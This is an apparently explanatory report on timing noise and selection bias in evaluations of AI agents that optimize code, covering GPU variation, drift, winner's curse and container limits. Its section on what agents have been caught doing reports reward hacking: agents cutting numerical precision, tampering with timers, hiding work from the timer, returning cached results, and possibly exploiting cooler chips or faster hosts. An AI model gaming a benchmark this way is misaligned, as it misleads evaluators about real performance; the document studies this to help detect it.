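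The study defined variation as the range between the whiskers of a box plot, divided by the median. This measure excludes outliers, the slowest of which took 1.5 times as long as the median GPU.

| Cluster | GPU | Cooling | Variation between GPUs | Median variation on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | NVIDIA V100 | Water | 8% | 0.12% |
| Longhorn | NVIDIA V100 | Air | 9% | 0.44% |
| Vortex | NVIDIA V100 | Water | 9% | – |
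| Corona | AMD MI60 | Air | 7% | 6.06% |
| Frontera | NVIDIA RTX 5000 | Mineral oil | 5% | – |

On Summit and Longhorn, repeated runs on one GPU gave nearly the same result, while results from different GPUs differed by 8 or 9 per cent. An evaluator could time a kernel a hundred times on one of those GPUs, see almost no scatter, and still get a result several per cent different from another GPU's. On Corona, repeated runs on a single GPU varied almost as much as runs across the whole cluster, so one run was weak evidence of whether a particular GPU was slow.

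Clock speed explained most of the performance differences between the NVIDIA V100s, but temperature did not. Two GPUs on Vortex both averaged 44 °C and drew nearly the same power, but their median clock speeds were 1,327 and 1,440 MHz, and their runtimes differed by 8 per cent. Water cooling narrowed the range of temperatures but not of clock speeds, which suggests that the variation comes from the chips themselves.

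The variation depended as much on the kind of work as on the cluster. Across Longhorn, two memory-bound programs varied by only about 1 per cent, while training an image-recognition network varied by 14 per cent on a single GPU and 22 per cent on four GPUs at once. When several GPUs have to finish each step together, the step takes as long as the slowest one. An agent that turns a memory-bound kernel into a compute-bound one can therefore make its speedup depend more on the machine.

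Sinha and colleagues also tested 12 V100s whose settings they could change. Fixing the clock and power settings left the variation in speed about the same, but lowering the power limit from 300 to 150 watts doubled it to 18 per cent. Applying the same power cap to every host can therefore increase the differences in speed between them.

The problem persists in newer data from Meta. In *PRISM*, Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) timed matrix multiplications on more than 20,000 NVIDIA GPUs of four models, from the V100 to the H200. Runtimes varied by 1.6 to 14 per cent between GPUs, depending on the hardware and where it was installed. Over a thousand repetitions on one typical GPU, runtimes varied by 1 to 6.5 per cent.

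Heat mattered more in this fleet. Golden and colleagues attributed 76 per cent of the frequency changes in one set of repetitions to the software temperature limit. Across 286,212 fully busy H100s, the average clock speed ranged from about 945 to 1,980 MHz, although some of that range probably reflects the different jobs they were running.

A slow GPU often stays slow. Eight of the ten slowest GPUs on Longhorn's matrix test were also outliers when training the image-recognition network. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025) describes benchmarking every GPU as a one-time task because a GPU's relative performance is consistent over time. That is too optimistic for GPUs with cooling faults, since a repair may suddenly change their speed. On Frontera, two very slow GPUs led operators to investigate the pump that circulated oil in the GPUs' cabinet.

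The host assigned to an agent affects its evaluation result. On Longhorn, 18 per cent of GPUs were 6 to 7 per cent slower than the fastest, so a user requesting one GPU had roughly a one-in-five chance of getting a slower one. An agent on a slower GPU has time for fewer experiments than an equally capable agent on a faster one.

### A compiler run that moved the timing process

A result can also change on a single host if the program that launches the kernel moves to another CPU core. In *Where Did My Microseconds Go?*, Arellano describes this happening in Wafer's test suite for AI-written GPU kernels, which was running on an NVIDIA B200. The harness timed a reference kernel, compiled the candidate for about 30 seconds, and then timed it. During compilation, the operating system moved the launching process from core 255 to core 118.

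Each CPU core has a small cache for data it uses often. The new core's cache did not yet hold the data that the process reads whenever it launches a kernel, so the process had to fetch it from slower memory during the first launches.

| Kernel and conditions | Time |
|---|---|
| Reference, before compilation | 16.39 µs |
| Candidate after the move, no warm-up | 23.64 µs |
| Candidate after the move, 10 warm-up runs | 18.45 µs |
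| Candidate after the move, 100 warm-up runs | 18.45 µs |
| Candidate without a move, no warm-up | 18.89 µs |

The first timing was 28 per cent too high and would have given the candidate a speedup of 0.69, compared with 0.89 after ten warm-up runs. The candidate was slower than the reference either way. Arellano writes that the candidate was 12 per cent faster once warmed up, but the timings show that it took about 13 per cent longer than the reference.

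The last row of the table supports the explanation. With the process pinned to its original core, the GPU was still idle while the compiler worked, yet the first timing was only 2 per cent above the settled value. An idle GPU clock alone therefore can't explain the 28 per cent penalty. The size of the penalty is less certain, because first timings after a move ranged from 19.20 to 36.07 microseconds in other trials.

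This error always falls on the candidate because the harness times it after compilation. The kernel runs so briefly that a delay of a few microseconds matters. GPU time stamps don't remove the delay if the GPU has to wait for the next launch between the two stamps. Wafer's suite made 500 warm-up runs, enough for the timings to recover, but a harness with little or no warm-up would have recorded the inflated figure.

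### Scatter and drift in a remote execution service

Averaging reduces random scatter. If single runs scatter by 9 per cent, the average of 20 independent runs scatters by about 2 per cent. But averaging does not remove a shift that affects many runs together, which can happen when the operator replaces the processors or the service becomes busier.

Both appeared when Chambon, Zheng and colleagues trained language models to write fast programs by rewarding them partly for speed (*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, 2026). They ranked each program's runtime among those of human solutions to the same problem, from 0 (fastest) to 100 (slowest).

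The programs first ran on the machines that were also doing the training. Across 23 problems, the rank of unchanged code differed by an average of 41 points between its best and worst runs. The standard deviation was 11 points. Four kinds of formula failed to convert these local timings into those of a separate execution service, so the two sets of timings did not differ only by a constant factor.

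The separate service gave each program isolated processor cores and reduced the standard deviation of the rank to about 2 points. To measure what remained, Chambon and colleagues reran 10,841 human solutions to 33 problems about 20 times each, producing nearly 27 million timings. The standard deviation of repeated timings averaged 9.1 per cent, or about 12 milliseconds. They describe the noise with a simple model:

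t_observed = t_true × (1 + m) + a

The proportional part, m, grows with the length of the run, as when a processor slows down. The additive part, a, is a delay that doesn't depend on how long the program runs, such as the time needed to schedule it. A delay of 50 milliseconds adds 50 per cent to the running time of a program that takes 0.1 seconds, but 1 per cent to that of one that takes 5 seconds.

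The shared shift had the same two parts. Chambon and colleagues compared the new timings with older stored ones for the same solutions and fitted a straight line:

t_new = 0.6306 × t_stored + 0.0529 seconds

When they repeated the campaign later, the slope was 0.6243 and the offset 0.038 seconds. Applying the two lines to code that has not changed shows what happens if a harness compares a stored baseline with a new run:

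| Stored runtime | New runtime, first campaign | Apparent speedup | New runtime, second campaign | Apparent speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 s | 0.116 s | 0.86 | 0.100 s | 1.00 |
| 0.50 s | 0.368 s | 1.36 | 0.350 s | 1.43 |
| 2.00 s | 1.314 s | 1.52 | 1.287 s | 1.55 |

The shift made long programs look faster and, in the first campaign, very short ones look slower. Multiplying by a single correction factor would not properly correct either group. The shift also changed the ranking. The rank correlation between stored and new results was only 0.54, where 1 means an identical order, and the straight-line correction raised it to 0.96.

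That correction was imperfect. In one test, candidate programs had an average rank of 48 against freshly timed human solutions and 68 against the uncorrected stored times. Correcting the stored times lowered the average rank to 39, which was 9 points too low. The line explained 99 per cent of the variation in runtimes for whole problems left out of the fit, but many human solutions differ by only a few milliseconds, so small errors can change their order.

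Under strict thresholds, a small shift in corrected runtimes greatly changed the results. Chambon and colleagues varied the offset used to correct a baseline model's runtimes while keeping the measured runtimes the same. Reducing the offset from about 50 to 34 milliseconds cut the share of the model's programs that were correct and among the fastest tenth from 38.8 to 1.2 per cent. The offset had changed by about as much between the two campaigns.

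The service also had short periods of trouble that error counts could miss. In the worst one, the share of attempts it resolved without a rerun elsewhere fell from about 98 to 54 per cent. The worst recorded step contained no explicit infrastructure errors because the service was still returning results, though inconclusive ones. A slowdown that changed only how long attempts took would be even harder to notice.

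### Setup details that should not matter

Controlling the hardware does not guarantee a fair comparison. In *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!*, Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009) tested whether the GCC compiler's O3 optimization level makes programs faster than the lower O2 level. They ran 12 standard CPU programs on lightly loaded machines while changing two details unrelated to either level.

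Link order is the order in which a tool called the linker joins compiled files into one program. Environment variables are text settings that the operating system passes to every program. The link order and the total size of the environment variables both affect where code or data sits in memory, and therefore how well it fits the processor's caches and other internal buffers.

They built a program based on the Perl language's interpreter with 33 link orders and ran each version five times at both optimization levels. The speedup from O3 ranged from 0.92 to 1.10, so an experimenter could honestly report that O3 slowed the program down or sped it up, depending on the order in which the files were linked. Five of the 12 programs produced such contradictory results on one processor. In a separate toy program, adding bytes to an unused environment variable often changed the runtime by about 33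 per cent, and once by almost 300 per cent.

More repetitions would not have helped, because each link order gave a reproducible result. The effect also appeared on a simulated processor, where the speedup of one compression program ranged from 0.8 to 1.1. Mytkowicz and colleagues could inspect the simulator's code, so they were able to trace the cause to whether a frequently executed loop fitted in a single cache line. They could not confirm this on the real processor because its manufacturer had not published enough detail.

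These processors are old, so the percentages don't carry over to a modern GPU server. The mechanism is still relevant to agents that optimize CPU code, because almost any edit can move other code in memory. *Quantifying Performance Changes with Effect Size Confidence Intervals* (Kalibera and Jones, 2020) says that even the names of variables and methods can affect the layout. An agent may therefore rename a variable, gain 3 per cent on one build and lose it on the next.

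Mytkowicz and colleagues recommend repeating the comparison with many randomly chosen setups and looking at the whole distribution of results. This increases the scatter but turns a hidden bias into variation that the evaluator can measure.

### An experiment that separates runs, days and hosts

An evaluator can find out which source of variation is largest by timing one unchanged kernel on several hosts over several days. *Measurement Process Characterization* (2019) describes how the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used a similar design to study instruments that measure electrical resistivity. An operator took six measurements a day on six days, then repeated the whole series.

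Suppose the evaluator chooses four hosts at random and makes five runs per host on each of three days, 60 in all. Every run starts a new process, waits for the clock and temperature to settle, times 200 launches and records the median. The 200 launches count as one result because they share a process and conditions. The evaluator also randomizes the order and time of the runs. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends this so that a change during the day doesn't look like an effect of the thing being compared.

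This invented table gives the mean of each day's five runs, in microseconds:

| Host | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Host mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,602 | 1,594 | 1,607 | 1,601 |
| B | 1,625 | 1,611 | 1,618 | 1,618 |
| C | 1,583 | 1,590 | 1,579 | 1,584 |
| D | 1,701 | 1,688 | 1,693 | 1,694 |

The calculation works upwards from the runs. It uses variances, which are squared standard deviations, because variances from independent sources add up.

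1. **Runs.** Calculate the variance of the five runs on each host and day, then average the 12 results. Suppose this gives 100, a standard deviation of 10 microseconds.
2. **Days.** Calculate the variance of each host's three daily means and average over the hosts, which gives 41.5. Random scatter between runs accounts for 100/5 = 20 of this. The remaining 21.5 is the variance between days, a standard deviation of 4.6 microseconds.
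3. **Hosts.** The variance of the four host means is 2,355. Runs and days account for 41.5/3 = 13.8 of it, leaving 2,341, a standard deviation of 48 microseconds.

If a subtraction gives a negative number, the experiment was too small to detect that source, and the evaluator can enter zero.

Here runtime varies far more between hosts than between days or runs. The estimate of the average runtime over all such hosts has a standard uncertainty of √(2,355/4), or about 24 microseconds, and doubling the number of runs on the same hosts would hardly reduce it. Treating the 60 runs as independent would give an uncertainty of only 5.6 microseconds. Spreading the 60 runs over 12 hosts, with five runs each on one day, would reduce the uncertainty to about 14 microseconds. Kalibera and Jones derive a general rule for dividing the available time among levels such as hosts, days and runs.

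The table shows that host D causes most of the 48-microsecond standard deviation. The other three hosts have a standard deviation of only about 17 microseconds. D may have a cooling fault or an ordinary slow chip of the kind that Sinha and colleagues found in every cluster. Four hosts are too few to tell how common such machines are. If host speeds follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 180 microseconds.

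The daily columns can reveal a shift shared by all hosts. A, B and D became faster on the second day while C became slower, so there is no clear shared shift here. If all four had slowed by 30 microseconds, the evaluator would look for a common cause such as a driver update. The calculation above treats each host's days as independent, so it would understate the effect of such a shift on the average. ISO's *Measurement uncertainty for metrological applications* (2005) covers designs with runs nested within days and days within hosts, but not a day effect that crosses hosts. Three days are also too few to detect the slower drift that Chambon and colleagues found. Detecting it requires repeating the experiment after weeks or months.

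A detail that stays the same in all 60 runs cannot contribute to any of the three variances. If every run uses the same link order, for instance, the results may agree closely but still share the bias that Mytkowicz and colleagues described. The evaluator must also vary the build to measure that effect.

To find out whether the hosts affect a comparison, the evaluator times the baseline and the candidate in every run and applies the same calculation to the speedups. If host D slows both kernels by 6 per cent, its speedup agrees with the others and the variance between hosts falls to almost zero. If the speedups still differ between hosts, the improvement depends on the machine, and a speedup from one host won't predict the gain on another.

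## How an agent's search turns uncontrolled conditions into a higher score

An engineer who compares two versions of a kernel can usually tolerate a 2 per cent scatter between timings. An agent that times 1,000 versions with the same scatter and keeps the fastest timing will report a gain of about 6.5 per cent, even if all the versions are equally fast.

Uncontrolled conditions can raise a score in three ways. The agent can keep a lucky measurement, such as a timing taken during a quiet moment on a busy host. It can adapt its program to the test machine, so that the program really is faster there but not elsewhere. Or it can change the conditions, for instance by letting the chip sit idle and cool before a timed run. None of these requires intent, because a search keeps whatever scores best. Remeasuring the winning program can help distinguish the three, but the result depends on where the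 evaluator does it.

| How the score rose | Repeat on the same host | Repeat on a new host |
|---|---|---|
| The agent kept a lucky measurement | Exposes it, if the lucky conditions have passed | Exposes it, but differences between hosts blur the result |
| The program is adapted to the test machine | Does not expose it | Exposes it, if the new host lacks the feature that the program relies on |
| The agent changed the conditions | Exposes it only if the change has worn off | Exposes a change made to the first host, but not one that the program makes wherever it runs |

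A rerun five minutes later may benefit from the same favorable conditions as the original run. If a program scored well because the machine room was cool that night, the evaluator has to rerun it on a warmer day or somewhere else to find that out.

### The best of many equal candidates

Selection bias is the overestimate that results from choosing the best of several noisy measurements and reporting that same measurement. Its size is easiest to calculate when the candidates are all equally good. Suppose K programs have the same true speedup μ, and each measurement adds independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The reading for program k is

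X_k = μ + σZ_k

where Z_k is a standard normal variable. The best reading is μ plus σ times the largest of the K values of Z. One such value is below z with probability Φ(z), so all K are below z with probability Φ(z)^K. Differentiating this gives the probability density of the largest value, and averaging z over that density gives its mean:

κ_K = ∫ z · K φ(z) Φ(z)^(K−1) dz

Here φ is the normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. The expected best reading is μ + σκ_K, and the selection bias is σκ_K.

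| Candidates tried | κ_K | Apparent gain with 2% noise | Apparent gain with 0.5% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0% | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.5% | 1.6% |

The last row makes sense because a normally distributed reading lies more than 3.2 standard deviations above the mean about once in 1,450 attempts, so 1,000 attempts have about an even chance of producing at least one.

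The bias grows slowly with the number of trials but in direct proportion to the noise. Averaging 16 independent timings per candidate cuts 2 per cent noise to 0.5 per cent, which reduces the bias more than cutting the number of candidates from 1,000 to 10. Some evaluation services are much noisier. Chambon and colleagues found 9 per cent scatter in single timings, and with that much noise the shortest of ten timings of one unchanged program would on average be 14 per cent below the mean.

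The agent's log would look like steady progress. Suppose the baseline's reading is the first of the 1,000 and the agent logs each new record. The second reading beats the first with probability 1/2, the third beats both with probability 1/3, and so on. These probabilities add up to about 6.5, so the log would typically show six or seven improvements even though the program never got faster.

Real candidates differ in speed, which makes part of the winner's lead real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for this case. If the true effects of the candidates have standard deviation s and the noise has standard deviation e, the expected share of the winner's lead over the average candidate that is real is

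h² = s² / (s² + e²)

With 1,000 candidates, and with the true spread between candidates (s) and the measurement error (e) both at 2 per cent, the winner scores about 9.2 per cent above the average candidate, and half of that is real. If s is only 0.5 per cent, the winner scores 6.7 per cent above average, but only 0.4 per cent is real. An agent that has used up the large improvements and is trying small edits is closer to the second case, so its late gains deserve more suspicion than its early ones.

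The formula assumes that errors are independent between candidates. Some errors are shared by all of them, such as the error in a baseline that the harness timed only once, under unusual conditions. A shared error of this kind changes every speedup by the same factor, so it doesn't affect which candidate wins, and choosing more carefully between candidates won't correct it.

### Progress on a small test set

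Hu and Tang measured selection bias in language models that rewrite their own instructions. The noise in their experiments came from small test sets rather than timers. In each round, the model received its current instruction and some of its failures, then wrote four new versions of the instruction. The loop scored these on a fixed set of questions and kept the best one if it scored higher than the current instruction. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 questions the loop never used.

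The preregistered main study covered four combinations of model and task, with eight runs of each. The tasks were sorting questions by type, sorting bank customers' queries, and solving school mathematics problems. The loop's final score exceeded its accuracy on the unused questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the test set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

On the banking task, the score in the 16-question loops rose by 12.5 points, while accuracy on unused questions fell by 0.6 points, which is within the margin of error. On question sorting, the larger test set also led to better instructions, raising the smaller model's real gain from about 14 points to 24. In mathematics, the real gains stayed small regardless of the test set's size.

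The formula for selection bias predicted the average error well at the start of a run. For changes accepted in the first round with 16 questions, the measured gain exceeded the real one by 9.1 points on average, and the formula predicted 9.0. In individual settings, the prediction was off by several points. The formula also doesn't cover later rounds, when the loop has already made choices using the same questions.

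The bias also appeared in existing tools. GEPA, a program that evolves instructions for language models, reported an improvement of 18.8 points on the banking task when it used 16 questions to choose among instructions. The real improvement was 1.2 points, with a standard error of 1.7.

Stricter rules for accepting a change did not help over whole runs. One rule was to choose a winner on half of the questions and accept it only if it also won on the other half. Runs with this rule ended 1.6 points behind runs that simply kept the best-scoring change, a difference that could be chance. Scoring the first and last instructions separately, on 64 unused questions, worked better. It removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. An error of 5.7 points is still as large as many of the gains, so a small separate test corrects the bias but may not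 show whether a modest improvement is real.

These figures don't transfer directly to timing, because Hu and Tang did not test code optimization and their fixed questions behave more like a host than like timer noise. Scoring an instruction again on the same 16 questions gives nearly the same inflated result, just as timing a program again on the machine it is adapted to gives the same fast time. Exposing the error requires new questions or, for timing, new hosts.

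### How a lucky result blocks later improvements

A lucky reading overstates the current gain and, if the agent stores it as the score to beat, makes later improvements harder to detect. After 100 equally fast candidates are measured with 2 per cent noise, the stored score is about 5 per cent above their true speed. A new version that is 3 per cent faster then beats the record only if its own reading is more than 2 per cent too high, which happens 16 per cent of the time. It would win 93 per cent of the time if the stored score were correct.

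Tian, Hu and colleagues ran into this problem in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026). They had one AI model repeatedly rewrite the scaffold of another model that was solving travel-planning tasks. The scaffold, which they call a "harness", is the prompts, tools and rules around a language model. In an early series of experiments, one lucky evaluation set the score to beat too high, and the loop rejected the next eight candidate scaffolds.

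They then began to measure every accepted scaffold again before comparing anything with it. Each score was the average of four runs over 48 tasks, and in each round the loop chose between two candidates. Three of the ten edits accepted for the smaller model show how much the second measurement could change:

| Round | Score to beat | Winning reading | Measured again | Apparent gain | Gain after second measurement |
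|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.243 | 0.316 | 0.282 | 0.073 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 0.281 | 0.327 | 0.288 | 0.046 | 0.007 |
| 11 | 0.288 | 0.323 | 0.305 | 0.035 | 0.017 |

Tian and colleagues estimate that their method can't resolve differences below 0.035. All three edits reached that threshold on the first measurement, but only the edit in round 8 exceeded it on the second.

Selection alone probably doesn't explain drops this large. With the typical noise in these scores, choosing the better of two equal candidates should inflate the winning score by only about 0.006. Scores of one unchanged configuration also differed by up to 0.05 between nights, so drift may have contributed. The effect was weaker for a larger model. Its three accepted edits scored 0.380, 0.379 and 0.374 when they won, and 0.377, 0.366 and 0.390 when measured again, so the third improved.

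Hu and Tang call this obstacle lock-in and found indirect signs of it. With 16 questions, changes that replaced an already selected instruction overstated their gain by 5.2 points on average, but the formula for fresh questions predicted 9.7. An inflated record would shrink the overstatement, because the gain is measured from an old score that luck had also raised. But the experiment did not isolate the cause, and drawing new questions every round did not raise the final gain in the one setting where they tried it.

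Measuring the current program again alongside every candidate removes the inflated record, but noise can still lead the agent to accept edits that slow the program down. Suppose every edit makes the program 0.5 per cent slower, and each timing has 2 per cent noise. The slower version will still win about 43 per cent of the comparisons. The agent will therefore accept about 43 of 100 edits, and the program will take nearly a quarter longer to run, although every accepted edit looked like an improvement. Occasionally comparing the current program with the original would reveal the slowdown.

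### Noisy timings as rewards

Timing noise can also affect the agent's training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes programs, receives a reward for each one and becomes more likely to write programs like those with high rewards. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model this way to write faster GPU code, with the speedup as the reward.

The training method compares several programs written for the same task. It subtracts the group's average reward from each program's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This works well when the programs differ in speed, but when they don't, the standard deviation is mostly noise, and dividing by it magnifies small random differences in reward.

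Suppose four equally fast programs receive measured speedups of 0.99, 1.00, 1.01 and 1.04. After the calculation, the last one has a reward of about 1.6. Speedups of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4 would have given it the same reward. The model is therefore trained as strongly on a chance difference of 3 per cent as on a real difference ten times as large.

Random noise favours different programs at different times, so over many examples it mainly slows learning. A systematic effect does more harm. If the harness always times one kind of program on a cooler chip, the model learns to write that kind of program.

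Noise also enters through the prompts. CUDA-L1 shows the model two earlier programs with their scores and tends to choose high-scoring ones. A program that scored high because of one lucky timing measurement can therefore be shown repeatedly as an example of good code.

Li and colleagues saw large differences between timings of identical code, so they gave each evaluation its own GPU, ran the baseline and the candidate in random order, and spent 30 minutes on each candidate. They then split the results into seven groups, took the median of the group averages and rounded speedups towards 1. They discarded any evaluation where the variance between the groups exceeded 0.005. That limit is fairly loose for small gains, because it allows a standard deviation of up to about 0.07, or 7 per cent for a speedup near 1.

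False large speedups still appeared occasionally, so Li and colleagues timed a program again on another GPU of the same model if its speedup exceeded 3 or was more than twice the previous best. They accepted the result only if the two measurements differed by less than 10 per cent. This catches many readings that are high by chance and some adaptation to one GPU. However, a program that gains 15 per cent from a peculiarity of the first GPU would normally not be retested on the second.

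### A circuit adapted to its chip

The best-documented case of a search adapting to physical hardware comes from Thompson (1996). *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose internal connections software can rewrite. A computer loaded each candidate circuit onto the real chip, measured its performance and used the best candidates to produce new ones, a procedure that closely resembles an optimizing agent's.

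The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at a high voltage for one and a low voltage for the other. Thompson provided no clock, which would have made the task easy. The circuit could use only 100 of the chip's 4,096 logic cells. Each cell reacts within nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones change.

1. The algorithm started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, each of which specified how the 100 cells were set and connected.
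2. The computer loaded each string onto the chip and played ten half-second tones, five of each frequency, in random order.
3. The score depended on the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones.
4. The best circuit passed unchanged into the next generation. The other 49 places went to mixed and slightly altered copies of circuits, with the better ones more likely to become parents.

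The winning circuit in the first generation gave a constant output whatever the tone, and won only because noise in the measurement raised its score slightly above zero. Later circuits did improve, and from about generation 4,100 the best one made no visible mistakes. Thompson stopped after 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held each cell's output constant in turn and checked whether the circuit still worked. The circuit needed only 32 cells. Some of these had no connecting path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson held them constant. They probably influenced neighbouring cells through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, which chip designers normally try to keep from affecting a circuit's behaviour. Later attempts to simulate the circuit, or to rebuild it from separate components, failed to reproduce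 its behaviour.

Thompson then tested how the circuit's behavior depended on temperature. During the evolution, the chip's case had stayed within 5 °C of 31.2 °C, and the circuit worked perfectly across that range. He heated the chip to 43.0 °C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening. At each of these temperatures, the output for one of the two tones pulsed briefly to the wrong voltage.

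Thompson also loaded the final population onto a different part of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7 per cent, but another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score there. After 100 more generations, the population had fully recovered. Performance was also worse in later tests on a second, nominally identical chip. Performance therefore depended moderately on the particular piece of silicon, but further evolution could easily repair the loss.

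The finished circuit tolerated the temperature variation that had occurred during the search, but its score fell when it was moved from the location on the chip where the whole search had taken place. Thompson therefore planned to make robustness part of the score. Each candidate's score would depend on its performance across about ten chips from different batches, running at different temperatures and supply voltages. The chips would work in parallel, so the search would take no longer. Thompson expected this to favour circuits that work in general but was not certain it would, because no set of chips could cover every combination of conditions.

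Thompson returned to the problem in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998) and, with Paul Layzell, in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000).

The same idea applies to agents that optimize code. Suppose an edit makes a program 4 per cent faster on one host and has no effect on three others. An agent that uses only the first host measures a 4 per cent gain. The gain is 1 per cent if the score is the average over all four hosts, and zero if the score is the result on the worst host. An agent can also adapt its edits to all four hosts, so the evaluator still needs a final measurement on a host that the search never used.

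A search can also exploit something outside the chip. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes an evolved network of transistors that picked up and used radio waves from a nearby computer. According to Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), the circuit was supposed to generate a signal of a certain frequency, but it instead worked as a radio and passed the computer's signal on to the measuring instrument. The experiment rewarded a signal at the output, whether or not the circuit had generated it. Repeating the test on the same bench with the computer running would have confirmed the result, while switching the computer off would have revealed where the signal came from.

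GPU programs have less freedom than these circuits, because a program can't rewire the processor, whose digital logic is designed to give the same answers at any permitted temperature. But an agent can still choose a balance of arithmetic and memory traffic that happens to suit one machine's clock speed and cooling. Whether this counts as a fault depends on what the score is meant to measure. The gain is real for someone who will run the program only on that machine.

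CUDA-L1 offers some evidence on how well machine-written GPU code transfers. Its programs were optimized on NVIDIA's A100, where their median speedup was 1.42. On four other GPU models, the median ranged from 1.18 to 1.34. Most of the programs were therefore still useful on other models, but part of the typical gain disappeared. The comparison does not show how much results would differ between two A100s, and it would not reveal a gain of a few per cent from adaptation to a single chip.

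### What current agents have been caught doing

Language-model agents do raise scores by illegitimate means, and the known cases in GPU optimization are common enough to matter. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, an NVIDIA benchmark of 235 GPU programming problems, let a group of agents optimize the code and checked every submission. The checks flagged 589 submissions, or 14.5 per cent. These were the most frequent types:

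| What the submission did | Flagged submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated with less numerical precision than the task required | 259 | 6.4% |
| Interfered with the functions used for timing | 134 | 3.3% |
| Did work where the timer did not record it | 100 | 2.5% |
| Returned saved results instead of calculating them again | 67 | 1.6% |

The share comes from one system of agents under one set of rules. Some of the checks used a language model to read the code, and the model can miss an exploit or flag a legitimate program, so the true share may be higher or lower.

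Li and colleagues found a higher rate early in the training of CUDA-L1. Of 250 programs, one for each task, 82 exploited a gap in the timing method by running part of their work outside the measured interval. This produced a false overall speedup of 18 times. After Li and colleagues changed the timing method and added other safeguards, the final model's average speedup was 3.12 times.

The 33 and 14.5 per cent rates are not directly comparable because CUDA-L1 counted one program per task from a model whose training had rewarded the exploit, while SOL-ExecBench counted every submission from agents working under checks. Both show that agents find weaknesses in a harness without being told to look for them.

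Repeating the measurement on the same host or a new one would not have exposed most of these exploits, because a program that hides work from the timer hides it on every machine that uses the same timer. The false speedups would also have passed Li and colleagues' rule of confirming large speedups on a second GPU. To catch them, an evaluator needs to use a different timing method or inspect the code.

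Lin and colleagues calculate a physical limit, the shortest time in which the hardware could do the necessary arithmetic and memory transfers, and investigate any program that appears to run faster. This check may well catch the most extreme cases, such as a program that hides most of its work, but it will miss a 5 per cent gain from a cooler chip unless the program was already within 5 per cent of the limit.

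Both studies list only software exploits. Neither includes a case in which an agent manipulated heat, clock speed or the choice of host, so the risk that agents will do so is an inference. The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because the checks in SOL-ExecBench inspect code, outputs and the timing functions, and would probably pass a valid program that had run on a cooler chip. However, the benchmark locked the GPU's clock, which removed much of what an agent could gain from a cooler chip.

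Agents already interfere with timing when software permits it, and physical conditions can change a score by several per cent, so an agent's search may exploit those conditions too. An agent may influence them through ordinary permissions, since it often decides when to submit a program and what runs on the machine beforehand. In some evaluations it can also resubmit until the scheduler assigns another host. If hosts of one model differ in speed with a standard deviation of 2 per cent, submitting the same program to ten of them and reporting the best result raises the score by about 3 per cent. Repeating the measurement on the host that gave the best result would reproduce the gain, because a fast host usually stays fast, but timing the baseline on the same host would remove most of it.

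An agent that searches for the largest gain will probably exploit software flaws before physical conditions, because a flaw in the timing method can multiply a score, while a cooler chip or a faster host typically adds a few per cent. Once the evaluator has fixed the software flaws and legitimate improvements have shrunk to 1 or 2 per cent, physical conditions may offer the largest gains left.

An agent could influence the conditions without planning to. Programs that take longer to compile give the chip more time to cool before the timed run, as in the earlier example of the exact copy, so a search may come to favour them. The same effect would occur on every host with the same harness, so a measurement on a new machine would show the same advantage. Recording the chip's temperature and clock speed during both timings would reveal the difference.

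## Setting the processor, memory and time limits an agent works under

When an evaluation scores an agent's success rather than its program's speed, limits on memory, processor cores and time determine what the agent can attempt. An agent that runs out of memory while installing a library may fail a task it would have solved on a larger machine.

Terminal-Bench is a widely used evaluation in which agents type commands to carry out jobs such as compiling software, repairing data pipelines and fitting statistical models. Each attempt runs in a container, an isolated environment that often shares its host machine with other containers.

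### Guaranteed allocations and hard limits

Kubernetes, a common system for running containers, accepts two numbers for each resource. According to Kubernetes' *Resource Management for Pods and Containers*, the "request" is the amount the host reserves for the container, and the "limit" is the most the container may use. The container can exceed its request, up to its limit, when the host has spare capacity.

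A container that reaches its processor limit has to wait for its next share of processor time, so its work slows down. In Kubernetes, this is called throttling, although the chip's clock speed doesn't change. If a program exceeds its memory limit, the operating system may kill it rather than slow it down.

Suppose a task sets both the memory guarantee and the memory limit to 2 GB. The agent's work normally needs 1.4 GB, but one compilation step briefly needs 2.2 GB. The operating system may kill the container during that step, even if the agent is hours into a correct solution. With the same guarantee and a 6 GB limit, the step would usually finish normally.

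An evaluator can accidentally make the guarantee equal to the limit, because Kubernetes normally uses the limit as the guarantee if the configuration states only a limit.

### Anthropic's experiment

When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on its own Kubernetes cluster, its scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and up to 6 per cent of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. The cluster treated each task's specified resources as both a guaranteed minimum and a limit, while the leaderboard's provider let containers exceed them temporarily.

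In an experiment described in *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026), Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource configurations, from strict enforcement of the specification to no cap, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks.

| Hard limit | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| The specification | 5.8% | – |
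| Three times the specification | 2.1% | Just under 2 points higher (p = 0.40) |
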